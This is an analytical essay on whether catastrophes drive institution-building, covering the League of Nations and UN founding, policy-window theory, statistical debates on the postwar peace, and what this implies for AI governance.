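# Institutions Built After the World Wars, and Whether AI Governance Needs a Catastrophe First

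## What is the claim that catastrophes teach societies to build institutions?

After each of the two world wars, governments set up organisations meant to prevent a repeat. They founded the League of Nations after the First World War, and the United Nations (UN), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank after the Second. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, followed twelve years after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. All of these fit the strict definition of an international organisation, which is a body set up by agreement between at least three states, with a permanent secretariat, regular meetings and a budget.

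Transformative AI, meaning AI able to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, may bring dangers that no existing body has the authority to deal with. If governments needed a world war before they would build the UN, perhaps they will need an AI disaster before they build anything comparable for AI. The London institute Chatham House comes close to this view. Its *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) says that rapid progress towards global rules for AI may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Chatham House wants decision-makers to be ready if a crisis comes, though it does not wish for one.

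### The events, 1914 to 1970

| Date | Event | What happened, or what the body is for |
|---|---|---|
| 1914–1918 | First World War | War among the great powers, centred on Europe |
| 1919–1920 | League of Nations | To settle disputes between states peacefully and protect members from attack |
| From 1929 | Great Depression | Output, employment and trade collapse across much of the world |
| 1939–1945 | Second World War | War across Europe, Asia, Africa and the oceans |
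| July 1944 | Bretton Woods conference | Plans the IMF, to oversee exchange rates and lend to countries short of foreign currency, and the World Bank, to lend for reconstruction and development |
| June 1945 | UN Charter signed | To keep international peace and promote cooperation among states |
| August 1945 | Hiroshima | The United States drops an atomic bomb on a city for the first time |
| 1957 | IAEA | To promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy and check that they do not serve military ends |
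| 1968–1970 | Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) | To stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons; opens for signature in 1968, in force from 1970 |

Delegates met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, a month after the Normandy landings, when the war was still far from over. The UN Charter was signed about six weeks before Hiroshima, so its drafters were not responding to the bomb. The NPT has no secretariat of its own and relies on the IAEA for inspections.

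### Inadequacy pessimism

Inadequacy pessimism is the view that societies will fail to act on a danger even when people know about it and could reduce it. The name comes from *Inadequate Equilibria*, a short book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group where Yudkowsky works, published it in November 2017. According to MIRI's *Announcing "Inadequate Equilibria"* (2017), two of the chapters are about how a society can in principle neglect obvious improvements and why ours does in practice.

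*Inadequacy and Modesty* (Yudkowsky, 2017) is mainly about when an outsider can reasonably believe that experts have missed something, rather than about catastrophes. Yudkowsky's answer extends the economist's idea of an efficient market. Anyone who spots a badly mispriced share can make money by trading it, and the trade pushes the price towards its correct level, so obvious errors don't last. Many institutions lack this kind of correction. When nobody with the power to fix a mistake gains by fixing it, even an obvious one can last for years.

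Yudkowsky's example is the Bank of Japan, which he argues was creating far too little money and costing the country trillions of dollars in lost growth. Investors could see the error and had already priced it in, so they had nothing to gain by pointing it out. Only the bank's governors could change the policy, and they earned no more if the economy grew, so the error persisted without anyone passing up an easy profit.

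In a later chapter, Yudkowsky sorts the causes of such failures into three groups. Sometimes the people who decide are not the people who benefit. Sometimes one side knows things the other cannot check. And sometimes everyone is stuck in a bad Nash equilibrium, where no one can do better by changing course alone, though all would do better if they changed together. He puts most weight on the last.

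The argument can be extended to global dangers. A leader who takes precautions today may be out of office by the time they prove useful. Voters can't easily tell which experts to believe. A country or company that slows down by itself falls behind those that don't. In the book itself, Yudkowsky recalls that before 2015 people put a great deal of effort into making AI more capable and almost none into making its goals safe. *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022), by Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares, extended the pessimism to warning shots, which are events that make a larger future danger vivid to governments and the public without being globally catastrophic themselves.

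There are reasons to hold this view loosely. Yudkowsky warns in *Living in an Inadequate World* that a careless reader will find inadequacy in every institution, whether or not it is there. The Bank of Japan also reversed course less than a month after he had argued the point with a friend. A newly elected prime minister, Shinzo Abe, had campaigned on monetary policy, and a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reports real growth of 2.3% straight afterwards and attributes it to the new money. One good year is weak evidence about monetary policy, but the reversal is better evidence that an election can change a stuck institution without a new disaster.

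### The reply from disaster

The usual reply to pessimists is that societies do reform, but only after something terrible has happened. Political scientists have found some support for this. Dan Reiter (1994), in *Learning, Realism, and Alliances*, proposed that states tend to learn only from events on the scale of large wars and depressions, and tested the theory on the alliances that small powers chose in the twentieth century. The largest example is the institutions built after the world wars. Jack Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, describes the statesmen at Versailles in 1919 as trying to avoid the mistakes of the Congress of Vienna a century earlier, and those at Bretton Woods as trying to avoid the errors of the Depression.

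The reply also has a plausible mechanism, since a large enough disaster could weaken each of the causes on Yudkowsky's list. Leaders who have lived through a total war have shared in its losses. People can see without an expert's help that the old arrangements failed. States that are all rebuilding at once have a chance to change course together, which a bad equilibrium otherwise prevents. Whether this happened in the 1940s is a historical question, and there are rival explanations, including American dominance in 1945.

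As people usually put it, though, the reply runs together four claims:

1. The catastrophe changed what people in power believed.
2. The changed beliefs produced the institution.
3. The institution worked, in the sense that it made a repeat less likely or less bad.
4. It lasted long enough to matter.

Each can fail separately. Suffering does not reliably change beliefs. Yaacov Bar-Siman-Tov, in *Adaptation and Learning in Conflict Management, Reduction, and Resolution*, points out that Israel and its Arab neighbours fought four wars between 1948 and 1970 without learning how to reduce their conflict, and learned only from the war of 1973. Perhaps the losses were greater, the leaders more sensitive to them, the result less decisive, or the mediator (Henry Kissinger) more energetic. Bar-Siman-Tov does not claim to know which. So it isn't safe to assume that governments learn once the damage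 passes some threshold.

A change in beliefs does not always change policy. Levy cites Sarah Mendelson's research on the Soviet war in Afghanistan. According to Mendelson, Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader before Gorbachev's rise, had already concluded that withdrawal was necessary but thought it politically impossible.

A reform can also fail even when it follows from a sound lesson. Lebow and Zhang (2024), in *History, Learning, and International Relations*, give the example of the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along its eastern border between the wars. The planners had correctly learned from the First World War that defenders held a decisive advantage on the Western Front. But tanks and aircraft then changed, and the German army went around the fortifications.

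Whether an organisation lasts is a separate question from whether it works. It can survive for decades while doing very little, or lose its members or money despite doing its job well.

### What counts as learning

People use the word "learning" for several quite different processes, and Levy's article helps clarify it. Levy defines learning, in a definition Bar-Siman-Tov adopts, as a change in someone's beliefs or in their confidence in them, or the development of new beliefs, skills or procedures, through observing and interpreting experience. Levy deliberately doesn't require the new beliefs to be true, partly because the aim is to explain why policy changes, and mistaken lessons change policy too.

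Levy distinguishes two kinds of learning. Causal learning changes beliefs about what leads to what. For example, a finance minister might conclude from the 1930s that competitive devaluations make a slump worse. Diagnostic learning changes beliefs about the situation or the other players, as when a prime minister decides that a rival government will not keep its word. A catastrophe can produce either kind, and it may not produce the one that outsiders expect. Levy thinks Americans probably learned more from the Vietnam War about how to fight and keep support at home than about when to intervene.

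Learning can also mean changing an organisation's design. Organisations store lessons in rules, routines and forms, which can remain after the people who first drew the lessons have left, as a charter remains after its founders retire. This sense of learning matters most for institutions. It can also go wrong in a way that an individual's learning does not. Levy cites Lloyd Etheredge, who argued that the US government did not learn from the failed Bay of Pigs landing in 1961 partly because subordinates ran a personal risk if they told the truth.

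Policy can change without anyone learning anything. New people may take office who already held the new view, as may have happened at the Bank of Japan. Or the same people may respond to new circumstances without changing their beliefs. Levy calls this structural adjustment, and Bar-Siman-Tov calls a similar process adaptation. When a defeated state accepts the victors' terms, its leaders may have changed their minds only about their chances of winning.

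If catastrophes work by changing beliefs, AI governance might not need one, because a warning shot, a convincing demonstration or somebody else's misfortune might change beliefs too. Levy quotes Bismarck as saying that fools learn from their own experience and the wise from other people's. But if the world wars produced institutions by breaking some governments and leaving others in charge, even a frightening demonstration would be no substitute, because it would not change how power is distributed. Some scholars of organisations recommend learning through deliberate small losses, but Levy thinks this is more feasible for managers than for statesmen who face threats to national security.

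It is also hard to tell from the record which process was at work, because politicians cite history for effect. President Truman invoked Munich, the 1938 agreement that gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia. The political scientist Jack Snyder thought Truman was selling a policy already chosen, while Levy thinks the lesson was genuine. A founder's speech about the horrors of war is therefore rather weak evidence of learning. In Levy's account, experience changes beliefs, and governments then consider a new policy, overcome the obstacles to it, and finally mobilise political support. Anyone who argues that a war "taught" governments something should be able to show each step.

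The lessons that catch on are not necessarily the best ones. Lebow and Zhang argue that they tend to be simple, name a single cause and call for action, and that their appeal has little to do with accuracy. Even bad history can help. Lebow and Zhang consider the thesis of Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, a book on the outbreak of war in 1914, to be wrong, but President Kennedy took the book to heart, and it was arguably one reason for his caution in the Cuban missile crisis.

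### Policy windows

A government that has learned from a catastrophe still has to act before its attention moves elsewhere. The American political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of this in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that Kingdon pictures policymaking as three separate streams: problems competing for attention, proposals developed by experts and officials, and politics, such as the public mood. A policy window is a short period when a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide, making large reform possible. Joining the three usually takes a policy entrepreneur, someone who has invested time and resources in a proposal and can present it as the answer to the current problem.

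People often have to prepare a solution before anyone is interested in the problem, because once the problem gets attention there is no time to start from scratch. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that most policy windows close before anyone uses them.

Two nuclear accidents led to different responses. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Very little radiation escaped, and the United States tightened its own regulation, but no treaty followed. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread fallout across Europe. Within five months states had adopted two conventions, one on early notification of accidents and one on assistance. The harm had crossed borders, so the problem was plainly international. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and the Soviet Union was already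 a member.

On Kingdon's account, a catastrophe brings attention and perhaps some political will, but not a plan. Chatham House reaches much the same conclusion from its case studies, finding that governance born of crisis works best when it can draw on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. It is therefore important to know what groundwork for the postwar institutions existed before the wars ended, and who had done it.

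Kingdon's framework has weaknesses for this purpose. DeLeo and colleagues report persistent complaints that researchers use its terms without agreeing on what they mean. By their count, only 334 of 3,459 articles that cited the work between 2014 and 2022 applied it. Kingdon devised the framework to explain how issues get onto a government's agenda. Researchers have only recently applied it to international organisations, mainly the European Union. If a historian treats a reform as proof that a window was open, the argument is circular, and no case could disprove the theory. To avoid this, historians need to identify the problem, the proposal and the politics independently of the outcome, and also study disasters after which governments built nothing.

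## What did the founders of the United Nations learn from the League of Nations?

The officials who planned the United Nations left minutes, memoranda and drafts going back to 1940, so we can see what they thought had gone wrong with the League of Nations and compare that with what they built. Nearly all of them considered the League a failure, but they disagreed about why. Some thought it had too little power, while others thought its members had promised far more than they would ever do. Both views influenced the UN Charter.

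### How the League was meant to work

The League's founding treaty, the Covenant, came into force in January 1920 as part of the peace treaty with Germany. It created an Assembly in which every member had one vote, a smaller Council with permanent seats for the main victors, and a secretariat in Geneva. Under Article 5, most decisions in the Assembly or the Council required every member present to agree.

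The League was an attempt at collective security, in which member states promise to act together against any state that attacks another. In Article 10, the members of the League of Nations (1919) promised to respect one another's territory and independence, and to protect them against outside attack. If an attack came, the Council would advise on how to fulfil the promise. Under Article 16, if a member went to war in breach of its promise to try peaceful settlement first, the other members had to treat this as an act of war against themselves and cut off trade and financial dealings with it at once. But the Council could only recommend what each government should contribute to military action.

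The League had very little means of enforcing these strict duties. Wertheim (2019) writes in *Instrumental Internationalism* that its designers relied less on armed force than on "public opinion", by which they meant a common consciousness they believed already existed across the world.

The United States never joined, although President Woodrow Wilson had done more than anyone to create the League. According to Haynes and Ignatieff in *Mobilizing Public Support for the United Nations*, opponents in the Senate, led by the Republican Henry Cabot Lodge, feared foreign influence over American affairs, disliked the cost of worldwide commitments and resented Wilson's handling of foreign policy. Many senators would have joined on conditions, and in March 1920 a majority voted for the treaty with Lodge's reservations attached. They fell short of the necessary two-thirds, partly because Wilson had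 urged Democrats to reject the reservations.

### Manchuria and Abyssinia

In September 1931 the Japanese army invaded Manchuria, in north-eastern China. The following month, Japan's vote alone blocked a Council resolution that set a date for its troops to withdraw. The League sent a commission of inquiry under the Earl of Lytton, and in February 1933, seventeen months after the invasion began, the Assembly found against Japan. According to the U.S. State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, only Japan voted against the finding, and its vote did not count because this procedure excluded the votes of the parties to the dispute. The members agreed not to recognise the new regime in Manchuria but did nothing to remove it. A month later Japan gave notice that it was leaving the League.

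The League moved faster over Abyssinia (now Ethiopia). Italy invaded in October 1935, and within a week the Council had declared it in breach of the Covenant. Members imposed economic sanctions under Article 16 but left out oil, which the Italian army badly needed. Britain and France still hoped for Italian help against Germany. Italy conquered the country anyway, and the members lifted the sanctions in July 1936.

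The League's unanimity rule explains part of its failure over Manchuria but very little of its failure over Abyssinia. In 1935 the League reached a clear decision and started the procedure its founders had intended, but its strongest members would not risk war to see it through.

### Six years of planning

Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, put his assistant Leo Pasvolsky, a Russian-born economist, to work on postwar questions soon after war broke out in September 1939. The work produced little at first. Early in 1940 a committee of fifteen in the State Department agreed that the United States would probably never join anything like the League. According to Wertheim, the committee sketched a European body that would have its own air force and no unanimity rule, and that the United States would stay out of. One planner destroyed several drafts because they were too specific. The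 committee broke up after the German victories of May 1940, and the Council on Foreign Relations, a private institute in New York, did most of the long-range planning for the Department until Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

A new government committee first met in February 1942 under Sumner Welles, Hull's deputy. By the end of March its members had outlined the Security Council. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and perhaps China or France would make the decisions, and a few smaller states would sit with them, taking turns to represent their regions. Over the following months the planners dropped the duties in Articles 10 and 16. Instead, the great powers would decide in each case whether there was a threat to peace and what, if anything, to do about it. Pasvolsky took charge of the drafting after Welles resigned in 1943.

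The British did their own planning. Ehrhardt (2022), in *Delivering on Ideas*, follows a small Foreign Office department under Gladwyn Jebb, who had dismissed the League as irrelevant in the 1930s and called for a return to "Realpolitik". His main collaborator, the historian Charles Webster, hoped for an eventual world state. The two men wanted the new organisation for nearly opposite reasons but agreed on what form it should take. Webster considered Article 10 one of the League's major faults because governments, including Britain's, had refused to act on it. He argued that a rule defining too rigidly when to act was as likely to hinder peace as to help it.

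Jebb's planners considered an international police force but decided that no great power would accept one. They proposed instead that each country set aside some of its own troops, under the direction of a Military Staff Committee. The British Chiefs of Staff disliked this too, because Britain needed to move its forces freely around a scattered empire. Winston Churchill, the prime minister, preferred regional councils and wanted a United States of Europe. When the prime ministers of Canada, Australia and New Zealand sided with the Foreign Office in May 1944, Churchill withdrew his own paper but kept pressing for the European scheme. In July, after Churchill had left the meeting early, saying he was "rather lukewarm" about the peace of the world in present circumstances, the Cabinet agreed to share the plans with Washington and Moscow.

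American, British and Soviet officials met at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington, on 21 August 1944, and the Chinese joined for a second round. They agreed on an assembly, a court, a secretariat and a Security Council of eleven, with permanent seats for the four governments and France. They disagreed about whether a permanent member should be able to block action in a dispute it was involved in. The Soviet delegates insisted that it should. The British delegate Alexander Cadogan was firmly opposed, and the Americans, who had begun closer to the Soviet side, came to agree with him.

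Jebb suggested a compromise, and Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin adopted it at Yalta in February 1945. Any Council member that was a party to a dispute would have to abstain while the Council was trying to settle it peacefully. Once the Council turned to sanctions or force, a permanent member could vote even if it was a party, and so could block action against itself. Ehrhardt thinks this compromise saved the organisation.

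Delegates from fifty states met at San Francisco from April to June 1945. They kept most of the great powers' plan, but the smaller states won some changes, as a comparison of the proposals reprinted in Teaching American History's *Dumbarton Oaks* with the final Charter of the United Nations shows. The General Assembly gained the right to discuss anything within the Charter's scope. States without a seat on the Security Council gained a say before the Council could call on their troops. The ban on using force now mentioned the "territorial integrity or political independence" of states. This is nearly the wording of the League's old Article 10, but League members had promised to defend each other, whereas UN members promise not to attack. The smaller states, led by Australia's foreign minister, Herbert Evatt, also tried to limit the veto. They failed because the great powers made it clear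 that there would be no organisation without it.

To win over the American Senate, officials briefed congressional leaders privately throughout, which Wilson had failed to do. Haynes and Ignatieff describe a campaign in which the government distributed some 2.1 million publications through more than four hundred citizen groups. John Dickey, who ran it, wanted to build public support before the final negotiations, because afterwards people could only say yes or no. The State Department's official position was more restrained. In *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State (MacLeish)*, MacLeish (1945) wrote that the Department had no inclination to "sell" the proposals, and that the public should know the organisation would not by itself prevent all wars.

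The Senate approved the Charter on 28 July 1945 by 89 votes to 2, while Japan was still fighting. The timing was partly deliberate. In 1942, Welles's planners had concluded that the peace conference should meet during the war, in case the national will to deal with such problems faded afterward.

### Covenant and Charter compared

| | Covenant (1919) | Charter (1945) |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | States named in an annex; the Assembly admits others by a two-thirds vote; members may leave on two years' notice | Founding states; the Assembly admits other "peace-loving" states if the Security Council recommends them; no clause on leaving |
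| Voting | Unanimity of those present, with some exceptions | Security Council: seven votes of eleven (since 1965, nine of fifteen), including all five permanent members on matters of substance. Assembly: a simple or two-thirds majority |
| Binding decisions | Articles 10 and 16 fix members' duties in advance; the Council advises and recommends | Members must carry out the Security Council's decisions; the Council judges each case as it comes |
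| Armed force | The Council recommends what forces members should send | The Security Council may take military action, with forces that members promise to supply under later agreements |
| Economic and social work | Committees and technical bodies, mostly under the Council | A separate Economic and Social Council, under the Assembly's authority |

The founders designed the UN's membership rules to avoid the League's failure to recruit and keep the great powers. The League began without the United States, Germany or the Soviet Union, and Japan, Germany and Italy all gave notice and left. The founders omitted an exit clause from the UN Charter, but this could help only a little, since nobody can force a state to stay. They relied mainly on offering the strongest states terms they would accept.

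In October 1931, the accused state blocked the League Council by itself. Majority voting in the Security Council prevents a non-permanent member from doing the same.

The change to binding decisions is harder to judge. The League's Council could only advise governments, and they ignored it, so the founders made the Security Council's decisions binding. But they also removed the automatic duty to respond to an attack. Every League member was legally obliged to respond when Italy attacked Abyssinia, whereas under the Charter members have no such obligation until the Security Council imposes one. Small states therefore lost a guarantee, although it had failed to protect Abyssinia.

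The founders' most ambitious plans were for armed force, but these achieved the least in practice. Under Article 43, all members were to sign agreements "as soon as possible" specifying the troops, bases and other help they would hold ready for the Security Council. Under Article 45, they would keep air force units available for urgent action. Haynes and Ignatieff trace the Military Staff Committee, which was to direct these forces, to the Allies' wartime joint command.

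No country has ever signed an Article 43 agreement. The Military Staff Committee reported in April 1947 that the five permanent members could not agree on basic principles. The Soviet Union wanted all five to contribute the same forces, while the others wanted each to contribute what it could best supply. Without the agreements, there were no air units either. The Security Council has also never produced the plan for regulating armaments that Article 26 calls for. Member states that have fought with the Council's approval have done so voluntarily. The remedy for the League's best-known weakness, its lack of troops, therefore never came into being, and the British Chiefs of Staff's objections in 1944 suggest that the plan was in trouble before the Charter existed.

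The League's work on health, finance and statistics had gone well enough that in 1939 a committee under Stanley Bruce, a former Australian prime minister, proposed giving it a separate governing body. The war prevented that, but the UN's founders took up much the same idea when they created the Economic and Social Council. Not everyone saw it as a priority. Jebb put economic passages into the British plans reluctantly, under pressure from Labour ministers. A Cabinet committee rejected the first full draft on the subject as too theoretical, and Webster had to write a shorter one.

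### Why the veto was itself a lesson

Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a decision of substance. Almost every member of the League's Council had a similar power under its unanimity rule, so the UN veto is less of a step back from the League's ideals than it looks. The American planners of 1942 meant to take this power away from the smaller states while keeping it for the great powers.

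The founders had several reasons to keep the veto for the great powers, and most of them came from the League. US senators who had balked at Article 10 of the League Covenant were unlikely to let a majority of foreign governments order American troops into a war. The Soviet Union was the only member the League ever expelled, after it attacked Finland in 1939, and Stalin said at Yalta that this must not happen again. The cases of Japan and Italy also seemed to show that condemning a strong state achieves little unless other members are willing to fight it. The condemned state leaves, and its victim is no better off. But if the other members did fight, they would have the great-power war that the organisation was supposed to prevent.

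The veto made the Charter weaker than the League Covenant against a great power. Under the League's rules, the votes of the parties to a dispute did not count when the Council or the Assembly adopted a report on it, so Japan could not block the Assembly's finding in 1933. The Yalta formula kept that rule for peaceful settlement but dropped it for enforcement. If Japan and Italy had held permanent seats under the Charter, each could lawfully have blocked sanctions against itself, which it could not do under the Covenant.

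The planners knew that the organisation would depend on agreement among the great powers. MacLeish listed good relations among them as a necessary condition for it to work. Cadogan wrote that everything depended on "the unity of purpose of those powers who are able to impose their will". The British Foreign Office was also preparing a defence system for Western Europe, officially against Germany and privately with the Soviet Union in mind. Its officials told the Cabinet that Britain should have such a system whether or not the world organisation came about.

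### Did the planners want a world organisation at all?

Stephen Wertheim, a historian of American foreign policy, accepts that the planners studied the League's failures. But in his account, this explains only how they designed the UN. It doesn't explain why the United States came to want such an organization, when hardly any American official had wanted one in 1940.

Wertheim dates the change to the fall of France in June 1940, when planners at the Council on Foreign Relations began calculating how much of the world the United States would have to defend. They started with a "quarter-sphere" from North America to the middle of Brazil, and the Council's economists thought the American economy would do tolerably well if it traded only there. By autumn, with Britain holding out, the planners had expanded the area to almost everything outside a German-dominated Europe. They wanted American military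 power to be supreme across all of it, which no earlier American government had sought.

The founders did not want a new League. For most of 1941, the plan was for the United States and the British Empire to police the world together. In August of that year, Roosevelt and Churchill issued the Atlantic Charter, a joint statement of war aims. Churchill had proposed mentioning an "effective international organization", but Roosevelt struck out the phrase.

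The statement disappointed many Americans. One participant in the planners' discussions said it "fell like a dead duck". The planners worried that an Anglo-American police force would look like imperialism and that the public would reject it, and perhaps reject any role abroad. They returned only then to the idea of a body open to every state. In March 1942 Welles told colleagues to assume that there would be one, although they had hardly discussed what it would look like. Three weeks later he said they required "a sop for the smaller states". Roosevelt resisted the idea until early 1943, when Welles persuaded him that the great powers would stay in control. Roosevelt then told Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, that the small countries would meet once a year or so to "blow off steam".

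If Wertheim is right, the universal form of the UN was mainly a way to make American leadership acceptable at home. This is nearly the opposite of a better-known theory by the political scientist G. John Ikenberry, in which the United States accepted limits on its power so that its lead would last.

### The historians' replies

In *H-Diplo Roundtable XXIII-20*, Thompson, Falcone and colleagues (2022) debated *Tomorrow, the World*, Wertheim's book-length version of this argument. William Hitchcock, the harshest of the five reviewers, asked for evidence that the Council on Foreign Relations had mattered and complained that Roosevelt was a minor figure in the book. He also asked why the government demobilised so quickly in 1945 and 1946 if it had chosen supremacy by 1941. Hitchcock defended the planners' motives as well. The League had collapsed partly because it could not enforce anything,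 and he thought it was sensible, not cynical, for Roosevelt to want rules that someone could enforce.

Wertheim replied that senior officials had no time in 1940 and 1941 to think about the postwar world, so the people who did are the right ones to study. He added that several of them later did the same work inside the State Department. He denied describing a plot, saying the same thing might well have happened without the Council on Foreign Relations because so many others were thinking along the same lines. He conceded that the United States put its global military position fully in place only during the early Cold War.

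Dexter Fergie raised what seems the most interesting difficulty in explaining the UN's origins. Gallup found that 33% of Americans favoured joining an international organisation in 1937, and 73% in 1942. Foreign-policy experts were still mocking the League for much of that time, so they are unlikely to have persuaded the public. Fergie also pointed out that other countries were willing to accept almost any terms to get the United States to join. Trygve Lie, the first UN secretary-general, recalled that nobody could allow a repeat of the League's tragedy, which he attributed largely to the American refusal to join.

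Fergie's figures change what Wertheim's thesis implies. If the planners adopted a universal organisation to please the public, ordinary Americans must have come to want one. Voters may have drawn that lesson from the League and the war before the experts did. But the polls can't show why people changed their minds, and Peter Slezkine, another reviewer, suspected that the planners' fears about public opinion were partly their own misgivings about ruling in the British style.

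The documents settle some of this. Welles's planners chose to have an organisation before they had worked out what it would do, and the minutes show them returning constantly to American opinion. The minutes are better evidence than speeches, because Welles praised Wilson in public as a "great seer" but in committee treated the League as a model of what to avoid. Dropping Articles 10 and 16 was also clearly deliberate. The minutes are much less useful for Roosevelt's own reasoning, which has to come from a few reported conversations.

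The British papers help to separate the design of the United Nations from the motives behind it. Jebb and Webster wanted to tie the United States to the defence of Europe, not to establish American supremacy, because they remembered what followed when the Senate rejected League membership in 1919. Yet like the American planners, they put the great powers in charge and rejected Article 10. They did this before the two governments had formally exchanged plans, though Jebb had visited the United States twice in 1943 for talks. Since the two groups had such different aims, their shared experience of the League is the most likely reason their designs were so similar. But the documents better support Wertheim's explanation of why the United States chose to build a universal organisation when an alliance with Britain was available.

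## Has the United Nations prevented another world war?

There has been no third world war in the 81 years since the United Nations was founded, but this doesn't show that the UN prevented one. A war between great powers may be as likely as it ever was, in which case the world has been lucky. Or the danger may have fallen for reasons that have little to do with the UN.

Even the length of the peace between great powers depends on which countries count as great powers. American and Chinese soldiers fought each other in Korea from late 1950 to 1953, so if China was already a great power in 1950, the peace began in 1953.

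### How surprising are 81 years without a world war?

Suppose that general wars, those that draw in most of the great powers, have the same chance of starting every year and come once every 50 years on average. The probability of getting through *t* years without one is then e^(−t/50). An 81-year peace like the present one would therefore have a probability of about 20% even if nothing had changed in 1945. The probability would not drop below 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance, until about 2095.

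The result depends on the assumed rate. If general wars used to come every 25 years on average, the chance of an 81-year gap is only 4%, but if they came once a century, it is 44%. There have been too few such wars to know the rate with much confidence. Europe had no general war for the 99 years between Waterloo and 1914, without anything like the UN, and then had two within a generation.

But if the rate had fallen after 1945 to one general war every 200 years, the chance of the peace we have seen would be 67%, more than three times the 20% chance of getting it by luck at the old rate. Someone who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely should now lean towards thinking that the rate fell.

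### Clauset's test

Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, ran a more careful test on real wars in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018). He asked whether the record since 1945 differs from what an unchanging process would produce. His data cover 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths.

In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, a later account of the same work, Clauset (2019) reported that a new war began every 1.91 years on average, with gaps much like those that chance would produce. Death tolls were extremely unequal. Above about 7,000 deaths, they followed a power law in which the probability of a war with *x* deaths is proportional to x^(−1.53), so wars at least ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare. If people's heights followed a power law, Clauset writes,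 most Americans would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone measuring them one by one would meet long runs of tiny people and could easily mistake a run for a trend.

Clauset defined a large war as one in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths.

| Years in which wars began | Large wars | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
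| 1914–1939 (part of the period above) | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Large wars became about half as frequent, but chance could explain the drop. Clauset tested this by simulating histories in which the risk never changes. He kept the dates of the 95 wars but gave each one a size drawn at random from the historical list, and repeated this many times. In these simulations, a stretch as peaceful as 1940–2003 had a 62% chance of appearing, and one as violent as 1914–1939 had an 11% chance.

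Clauset then estimated that the postwar pattern would have to continue for another 100 to 140 years before chance became an implausible explanation. If there had been no large wars at all after 2003, the wait would have been only a few decades shorter, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has already ruled out that scenario. The model also gives a 43% chance per century of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War, or about one every 161 years. At that rate, the chance of going 81 years without one is about 60%.

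Clauset thinks efforts to keep the peace have not yet changed the statistics "enough to tell if they are working", which doesn't mean they have failed. A dramatic change would probably have shown up, but with so few large wars, a moderate change could easily go unnoticed. He told the magazine Nautilus that a model that included where wars happened, who fought them and why might shorten the wait somewhat.

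### The disagreement over the long peace

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, made the best-known case for a real decline in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He relies a good deal on deaths relative to population. Clauset objects that the world's population has grown so fast that this measure nearly always shows a decline. Using it also means assuming that a war in Yemen would become deadlier if Canada's population doubled. But the two are measuring different things, since an individual's risk of dying in a war can fall while wars remain as frequent and as large as before. The frequency and size of wars matter more than the individual's risk for judging whether another world war is coming.

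Pinker's better argument is that the great powers once fought each other regularly and have now stopped. Clauset's test could miss this change because it pools wars among all states. Clauset himself notes that peace among the mostly European powers may have coincided with more wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, leaving the world total about the same.

Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb, who study extreme risks, reject the idea of a long peace. In a chapter of *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), they examined conflicts over the whole common era, concentrating on those with more than 50,000 casualties. Historians' estimates for old wars vary enormously, so they recalculated their results with 100,000 sets of casualty figures drawn from between the low and high estimates. They found that the time since the last great conflict doesn't help predict when the next will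 come, and that the risk has not been falling. Averages of past deaths understate the danger, because the worst possible war is probably not in the record yet. These findings are a good reason not to be complacent, but two thousand years of data are weak evidence about whether something changed in the last eighty.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, in *Only the Dead* (2019), tried to correct for the growing number of countries. Most pairs of states, such as Bolivia and Nepal, have no realistic way of fighting each other, so he counted how often the pairs that could fight did so. On this measure, states did not become less warlike during the Cold War, though they did after it ended. He also did not find that wars had become less likely to grow into enormous ones.

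Other statisticians have found changes in much the same data. A team in Oslo modelled wars of every size and found that they became less deadly at some point after 1945. Nils Lid Hjort, one of the team, told the University of Oslo's magazine Apollon that they were confident of the difference but not of the date. The Korean War was their best guess, but 1945 and the end of the Vietnam War were also possible. In *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020) found one change in the early to mid-nineteenth century, others around the world wars and another late in the twentieth century.

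The Oslo result and Clauset's can be reconciled. Ordinary wars are common enough for researchers to detect a change in their size, but enormous wars are so rare that almost any trend in them could be luck. So typical wars may well have become smaller, but nobody can yet tell from the data whether a world war has become less likely. The uncertain date of the change also makes it hard to credit the UN. A change in 1945 would fit the UN explanation, but one in the 1950s would fit nuclear deterrence better, and one around 1990 would point to the end of the Cold War.

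### What else could have kept the peace?

Nuclear deterrence is the most obvious rival explanation. After the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, both sides gradually became able to destroy each other, and neither could hope to win a general war. Deterrence doesn't explain the first four years after 1945, when exhaustion was probably more important. Nor does it prevent all fighting between nuclear powers, as India and Pakistan showed at Kargil in 1999. But it gives the few governments that could start a world war a direct reason to avoid one.

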